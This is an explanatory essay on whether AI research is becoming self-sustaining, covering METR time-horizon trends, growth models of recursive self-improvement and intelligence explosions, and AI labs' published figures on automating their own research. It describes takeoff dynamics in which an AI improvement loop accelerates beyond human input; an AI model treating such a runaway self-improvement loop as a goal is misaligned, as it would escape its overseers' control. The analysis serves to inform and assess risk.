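The estimate also depends on which models count as "the field". The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR included recent unreleased models. Outsiders can't easily check the higher figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

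Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an industry gains 15 index points a year, and its 50 percent horizon starts at 320 minutes and doubles every four months. The horizon grows by 37 hours in the first year and by 299 in the second. Progress for the same models is therefore accelerating sharply when measured in hours but steady when measured in index points. A definition on which AGI arrives when progress accelerates would give opposite answers on the two scales, and no further test of the models could settle which was right.

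The time a task takes humans isn't an even scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans about two to thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth on METR's plot could reflect models passing through this easier range.

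AI models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, according to Naam's analysis of figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He estimates that the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

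Finally, a system of any ability can be part of a fast-moving field. METR's long-run trend includes both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs in 2025. If a doubling every seven months were enough for AGI, GPT-2 would qualify. Adding a minimum level of ability would exclude it, but that minimum would then distinguish AGI from other systems. A company can still sensibly use acceleration as a trigger in its safety policy, because the policy governs its research and doesn't have to classify a model.

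### How long a verdict stays current

A rate does help in deciding how soon to repeat a test. Suppose someone requires a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours for AGI, and the best model reaches ten. The time left is

doubling time × log₂(40 / 10)

which is two doublings. The verdict "not yet" would last about six months at 89 days per doubling, eight months at four months, and thirteen at 196 days. The uncertainty about the horizon itself matters here too. If the true value were 2.3 times higher or lower than ten hours, the date would move by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate.

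Only judgments about the whole field go out of date in this way, because one model's result, such as GPT-5's score on the Hendrycks scale, doesn't change when better models appear.

Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. In mid-January 2026, when the leading model had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too conservative, though she didn't take the new estimate literally.

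Official assessments also struggle to keep up with the field. The first International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for policymakers, appeared in January 2025, and its contributors had published an update by October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 percent since the start of the year.

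A doubling time for software tasks can be used to decide when to retest AI on those tasks, but not on other abilities. If a definition of AGI requires good judgment about which research to pursue, that judgment would need to be measured repeatedly. METR's failed attempts to get useful new tests from AI are a starting point, but they don't yet show a trend.

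## What would make an AI improvement loop self-sustaining?

A field can advance quickly because of rising spending, cheaper chips or help from its own products. Only the last could keep up the pace without more and more outside input. In 1965, I. J. Good made the classic argument that it would. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow.

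But a series of improvements doesn't have to add up to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none ever reaches 120. Good's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that each gain in ability makes the next gain large enough for an explosion.

Cunningham quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how Chalmers uses the thesis in a proof by induction. If each system can produce a slightly more capable one, the result after enough generations is superintelligent. For example, a machine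 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and seven such steps would nearly double the starting level.

The thesis assumes that gains don't shrink, but in some real processes they do. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 percent faster on the first pass and 3 percent faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. This is a closed loop, since no person does any of the work, but it ends with a total gain of about 24 percent.

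The mathematician John von Neumann had described the two possible outcomes more carefully than Good did. In a passage published in 1966, he wrote that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Below that size the process degenerates, and above it each machine can build machines more complex than itself.

### When the gains keep up

A simple growth model shows where such a critical point would lie for AI software. The economist Charles Jones proposed the model's basic form in 1995 for technology in general, and several recent studies have applied it to AI.

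Let A stand for software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define it by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. On one simple measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings. The model is

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If β is 0.5, doubling the efficiency already achieved cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

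Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers those chips can run rises in step with the software's efficiency, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The pace rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The usual measure is the returns to research, r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop is self-sustaining if r is at least 1.

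The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |

All three loops are closed, but the last one slows down. It still makes the software about a thousand times as efficient in under 14 years, so a loop that isn't self-sustaining can change a great deal. The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes less than two months longer in the slowest case than in the fastest.

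Outside inputs can hide the difference for longer. With λ at 0.4, a laboratory could keep efficiency doubling every year by adding about 19 percent more chips each year, much less than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware spending that Genewein and colleagues estimate. A loop that narrowly fails to sustain itself could therefore seem to keep its pace for as long as investors kept paying for chips.

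Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Here the input is A, and the output is the absolute amount by which A rises each year. They add up the elasticities for every route by which A affects that amount. The direct route usually contributes less than 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other route goes through AI's abilities, since better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1. In the simple model, the two routes contribute 1 − β and λ, so the total is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

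The simple model may underestimate what the loop can do because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. A laboratory that doubled A ten times could run about a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher, but the copies would be no more intelligent. The laboratory could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent, which the model leaves out.

### How large is r?

Estimating r requires knowing how much research went into past improvements. If efficiency doubled nine and a half times while cumulative research effort doubled eight times, r would be about 1.2, but if effort doubled twelve times, r would be about 0.8. The estimate therefore depends on how researchers count effort, and on whether GPT-2's training cost is a good guide to progress in general.

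In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI that could replace the researchers at a leading AI company would set off a "software intelligence explosion", a burst of progress that needs no new chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, as earlier work did, that past progress in software makes further proportional progress harder. Any explosion would therefore have to come from a growing supply of automated researchers.

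In another 2025 study, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how fast such an explosion might be, using a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a central value of 1.2. The central value favours a self-sustaining loop, but outcomes vary widely across the range. With β at 0.25 and a first doubling of one year, ten doublings would take less than three years if r were 3.6 and nearly seventeen if it were 0.4.

The value of r also doesn't determine the size of the initial jump. Cunningham quotes Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace every human researcher. If that amounts to 900 times as much research effort, progress would at first be about 15 times as fast, even with λ at only 0.4. With r at 0.8, it would then slow by about 7 percent with each doubling. Someone living through the first year might still reasonably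 call it an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an AI improvement loop breaks even only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They tentatively put the present figure at about 9 percent.

### Experiments and weak links

The simple model also assumes that λ stays the same however many AI researchers there are. The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and programming, followed by six months of training runs. An AI that did the first part instantly would finish the project in six months instead of twelve, and running a million copies of it wouldn't shorten that.

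Economists call two inputs strong complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. If AI researchers and experiments are strong complements, λ will fall as the number of AI researchers grows on a fixed stock of chips. An estimate of r from years when laboratories were buying more chips would then be too high for a loop that runs without new chips.

Defenders of the software explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a training run needs half as much computation, the same chips can do twice as many runs. This reply works well for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but less well if testing an idea properly requires a model as large as the best current one, because those models keep getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more computing power.

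Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they would choose more informative ones and waste less time on bad ideas. It is unclear how much this would help, because laboratories have added researchers and chips at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in past data. Laboratories could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues for experiments on this subject.

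Other inputs could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, training data, and the computing power to run AI researchers and train their successors. They cite an argument that data is less of a problem because most algorithmic improvements also let a model learn more from the same data. They also describe an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more chips and data. That could relieve a chip shortage, but the loop would then include factories and power stations, which take years to build.

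Jones makes a broader version of the same objection with "weak links", the tasks that hold back growth until machines can do them. If AI does 90 percent of the work of research instantly and people still do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research can be at most ten times as fast. If people still do 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times. The last few tasks therefore matter more than the first 90 percent, and they may be the hardest to automate. Research "taste", the judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, may be one of them.

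A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, but it wouldn't be self-sustaining. Once people were the bottleneck, more capable AI wouldn't speed up research any further, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. The loop could accelerate again only if AI took over the tasks people still did. Jones's argument is therefore strong against a loop that automates most of research, but much weaker against one that automates all of it.

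### How long each trip around the loop takes

When r is above 1 in the simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If λ is 0.6, each takes about 93 percent as long as the last, so the times add up to a finite total, and efficiency would double infinitely many times within fifteen years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and this section calls growth that leads to one "singular". Probably nobody who works on these models believes that anything real would become infinite, but some expect growth to follow such a curve for a long way before other limits slow it.

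The philosopher Toby Ord examined this question in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). The simple model treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

Suppose each generation takes six months and each system squares the efficiency of the one before. Efficiency that starts at 2 rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years, and reaches about 18 quintillion after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each multiplied efficiency by a finite amount. The same is true for any other rule that gives each generation a finite gain.

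Ord proves that singular growth requires two things. Ability must grow without limit as the generations pass, and the generation time must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AIs doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

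A generation time that shrinks more slowly isn't enough. If the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, the next a quarter and so on, a thousand generations take about seven and a half years and a million take more than fourteen. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed, even if each one brings an enormous improvement.

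Real generation times probably have a minimum. Ord estimates that designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months, while replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Rewriting a model's harness might take only seconds, but he doubts that changing the harness alone could bring much progress. He thinks progress in an explosion might accelerate while AI shortened the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth towards a singularity a strong assumption, and expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape.

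This result limits how extreme a loop could become, but it doesn't make self-sustaining loops less likely, because a loop only has to maintain its pace to be self-sustaining. Ord adds that progress at ten times the present speed could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

He also warns against inferring too much from a few measurements. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the simple model would suggest a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would be faster than exponential and still never become singular. Whether growth is singular depends on the loop's entire future course, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Evidence that r is above 1 today supports an explosion, but it doesn't show that r will stay above 1.

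### The same AGI threshold at the end of different loops

Burtsev's September 2026 model separates the question of where AGI sits on a scale of ability from the dynamics that carry a system there. The dynamics depend on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing reduced the effect. χ is the fraction of that benefit left after testing, training and the rest of the development process. The denominator, σ, is how much harder research becomes as ability rises. If R is above 1, the effects of a small gain grow over successive rounds of development. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, so the effects fade.

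R equals r if ability is the logarithm of A, none of the benefit is lost, and the exponents are constant, because a then equals λ and σ equals β. Burtsev, however, lets R change as ability rises. He assumes that R rises as AI improves, because AI's contributions pass through the development process more smoothly, and falls near the limit of the current approach, because research gets harder.

His scenarios all use the same starting point, the same thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, and the same half-year delay before a gain in ability helps research. They differ only in the value of a. The value of R in the table follows from his formula.

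| Scenario in Burtsev's model | a | R on reaching AGI | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.12 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 0.74 | 13 | 12 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The AI systems that reach the AGI mark in these five worlds have the same measured ability, but superintelligence is more than seventy years away in one world and less than six months away in another. Burtsev set the pace of the no-feedback case so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the other values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the years aren't forecasts. Nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ directly.

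In the weak-amplification scenario, defining AGI as a self-sustaining loop would imply that AGI had arrived and then gone away, even though AI kept getting more capable. On a scale where present ability is 0 and the AGI threshold is 0.5, R is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the loop would become self-sustaining and then stop being so before AI reached the threshold.

More money and more researchers speed up progress in this model without changing R, because they multiply the benefits of feedback and the growing difficulty by the same amount. Sharing improvements between laboratories can change R. Suppose a small gain at either of two laboratories leads to further gains 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory would have a self-amplifying loop alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the pair would, because each unit of gain leads to 1.1 units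 across both. An auditor who examined only one laboratory would miss the loop, and attributing it to any one company's system would be wrong.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished two senses of "recursive self-improvement" in his June 2026 newsletter, in a passage Cunningham quotes. In the "maximalist" sense, an AI system can design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" sense, the term means "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, uses the maximalist sense.

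The maximalist sense depends on who does the work, so a loop that meets it could still slow down, as in the case where λ is 0.4. Because the prosaic sense depends on speed and allows people to keep doing part of the research, a laboratory could meet it years before any AI could design a successor alone.

Yampolskiy has a third, stricter usage. He reserves the term for a system that gets better at improving itself, with improvements that become more substantial over time. Buying more memory doesn't count, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but inventing a faster kind of memory could. Writing in 2015, he knew of no working software that met this standard.

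A compounding speed-up, Clark's prosaic sense, would be closer to a self-sustaining loop than full automation with shrinking gains, though it may sound like the weakest claim. To show that AI caused such a speed-up, a laboratory would have to estimate how much its output would have grown with the same chips and staff but last year's AI.

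## Is AI development sustaining itself now?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's part in their own research, but mostly on things that are easier to measure than that comparison, such as how much code AI writes. Outsiders have little other evidence. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

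Both companies have reasons to publish figures that show fast progress. Anthropic released *When AI builds itself* while it was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and investors may pay more for a company whose product seems about to improve itself. OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026) alongside an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Evidence of fast progress would strengthen the case for such rules. Still, both companies included caveats that weaken their headline numbers.

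### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that entered its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and because other software generated part of the remainder. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

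The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who decided what to write. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September, addresses this more directly by giving the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that this share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work, so a mistake that Claude tends to make could go unnoticed in both the work and the ratings.

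By OpenAI's count, its agents' total running time was less than its research staff's working time until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends a day solving the problem.

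OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August, including monitoring training runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

### How well AI does it

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a capability threshold, and people still choose the tasks and judge the results.

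The intern also needs a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Naam's less favourable reading is that the length of task the agents can handle has barely grown, but this could understate their improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks as trust in them grew.

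Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative, and shows a large improvement at one well-defined task.

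Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

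Choosing a problem is harder to test than solving one. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it chose the model's idea only about 20 percent of the time. Claude is getting better at suggesting a next step when a researcher has taken a wrong turn, but the results don't show that it has better judgment than the researchers.

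There is less evidence about whole papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. But in a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected the agents' papers. These are too few papers to establish a success rate, but the rejections are consistent with the other signs that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

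### From a faster task to faster progress

The share of code that AI writes, the speed-up on one task, the output of a research team and the overall pace of progress are four different quantities. Suppose a project takes 100 days. The team spends 10 of them making its training code faster, 30 on other programming, and 60 on running experiments and deciding what the results mean. If AI does the first job 52 times as fast (Anthropic's figure), those 10 days shrink to a fifth of a day. The whole project still takes just over 90 days, so it is only 11 percent faster. No speed-up on that job could save more than 10 days.

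If AI also does the other programming four times as fast, the project takes about 68 days. AI then writes all of the code and does one task 52 times as fast, but the whole project runs about 1.5 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has encountered it. As Claude wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and staff now have many more project ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agents. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but its chip supply had also grown, so agents alone can't explain the increase.

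The calculation could also underestimate AI's effect, because a team can change its mixture of work. If programming takes almost no effort, the team may try ideas that nobody would have bothered to program before. Claude made over 800 fixes in April that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes were useful but worth much less than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

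The broadest measure of output is a survey Anthropic ran in March 2026. It asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on an earlier Anthropic report, also notes that well-calibrated answers to surveys like this are difficult to get.

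Even a true fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by much less. If the extra work partly duplicates other work, so that λ is 0.6, software would improve about 2.3 times as fast. But progress also comes from buying more chips, which this gain would not speed up. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute normally doubles about 3.5 times a year. The faster software improvement would raise this to about 5.5 doublings a year, or 1.6 times the normal pace.

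The survey is therefore compatible with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, which finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The survey also roughly fits METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, most of which METR attributes to AI.

The system card's finding is good evidence against the most dramatic claims about AI research today, but weaker evidence against a self-sustaining loop, because in Burtsev's model the loop can start amplifying itself before any acceleration is visible.

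### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop's strength directly. They traced a small gain in software efficiency around the loop and calculated how much further gain it causes by multiplying three numbers. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

1. **The return to research.** This is r, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and the chips for experiments, so they set r at 1.
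2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Models trained with more computing power score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by about 4.5 points for each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency helps just as much. In the units of their formula, this number is 6.5.
3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They found almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

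With the first two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how much productivity actually rose per point, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, it rose by about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive.

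The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so the loop can't sustain an acceleration by itself. In this model, though, if outside research effort grows at a steady rate, feedback of 0.56 eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If outside effort stopped growing, progress would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the result is sensitive to the first number. Their literature survey lists several estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The table shows how the break-even point changes with these estimates if research effort still triples each year and everything else stays the same.

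| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Nine percent would be more than enough under the highest estimate, which covers the whole development process and not just the first stage of training. But 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 percent a point, which is below every row of the table. Total research effort also rises by less than people's productivity, because research uses chips as well as people. The loop was more likely than not too weak over this period, but the margin is too small to be confident.

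An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times over the next eight. The average gain would still be 9 percent a point, but the gain over the second half would be 13 percent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents much more valuable than before, but research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year. If it is, the return to research would be lower unless progress has sped up to match.

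The calculation leaves out the economic loop, because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. It also treats all software as one thing, but AI may improve some parts and leave others alone, which would produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one step needs by a factor of a hundred. The whole process would still need about half as much computing power as before, and the unchanged step would use nearly all of it. Further work on the first step would then save almost nothing. Some parts also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

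Companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. They could publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, which would help show how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would barely help, adding AI agents might not help much either.

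### After full automation

The paper by Chan and colleagues attracted attention partly because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

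Their own argument is mainly about what would happen if AI did *all* of the research. They estimate that one leading company's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. They also cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

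These values of r also affect the estimate for the present, because they lower Cunningham and colleagues' break-even point from 15 percent to about 13 percent (r = 1.2) or about 8 percent (r = 1.9). The latter is slightly less than their figure of 9 percent. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much a given amount of research achieves than about how useful AI is.

Chan and colleagues say the evidence on the need for chips is mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments already predict some results at large scale. Training runs can last three months or more, but a laboratory can improve an existing model without starting again.

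An episode at OpenAI suggests that experiments already compete for chips. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Experiments with other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, evidently because researchers already had other experiments waiting.

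However, AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it, and METR's review criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing this possibility. Some forecasters expect an even larger acceleration soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) cites a new forecast by the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast doesn't measure how strong the loop is now.

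### Is recursive self-improvement the new AGI?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) complained that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had become OpenAI's "new AGI" and noted that *Research acceleration* didn't spell out the abbreviation. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how companies took advantage of the term's sudden popularity after Anthropic's publication in June. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab", and OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems".

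Anthropic had just written that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic means only the fully autonomous case. METR's research note also describes other usages. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk follow the loosest, which counts any feedback, while Nathan Lambert follows one that requires super-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues say the loosest usage could describe almost any technology. OpenAI's September post refers to "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without defining any of them.

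The complaint about the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is therefore fair. But people who explain what they mean by RSI usually name something a company could measure, such as the share of research done without people or the strength of the feedback, whereas a definition of AGI depends on choices that no experiment can settle, such as which abilities count.

Whether progress is speeding up can depend on whether one counts hours or index points. Measuring the feedback also avoids this problem in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, because changing the scale of ability changes the second and third numbers in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. The choice of abilities still matters, since the loop might improve only narrow ones.

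OpenAI wants a rule requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Without an agreed definition of RSI, one company could comply by reporting how much research its AI does alone, and another by reporting how much faster its models are improving.

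## Did GPT-6 Astra count as AGI on each definition?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his own view of whether OpenAI had reached AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

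Brockman was vaguer about which model had reached AGI. At the briefing he said that people might look back and decide it was "about this model". A few days later he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the single big moment he once expected (Fortune, 2026).

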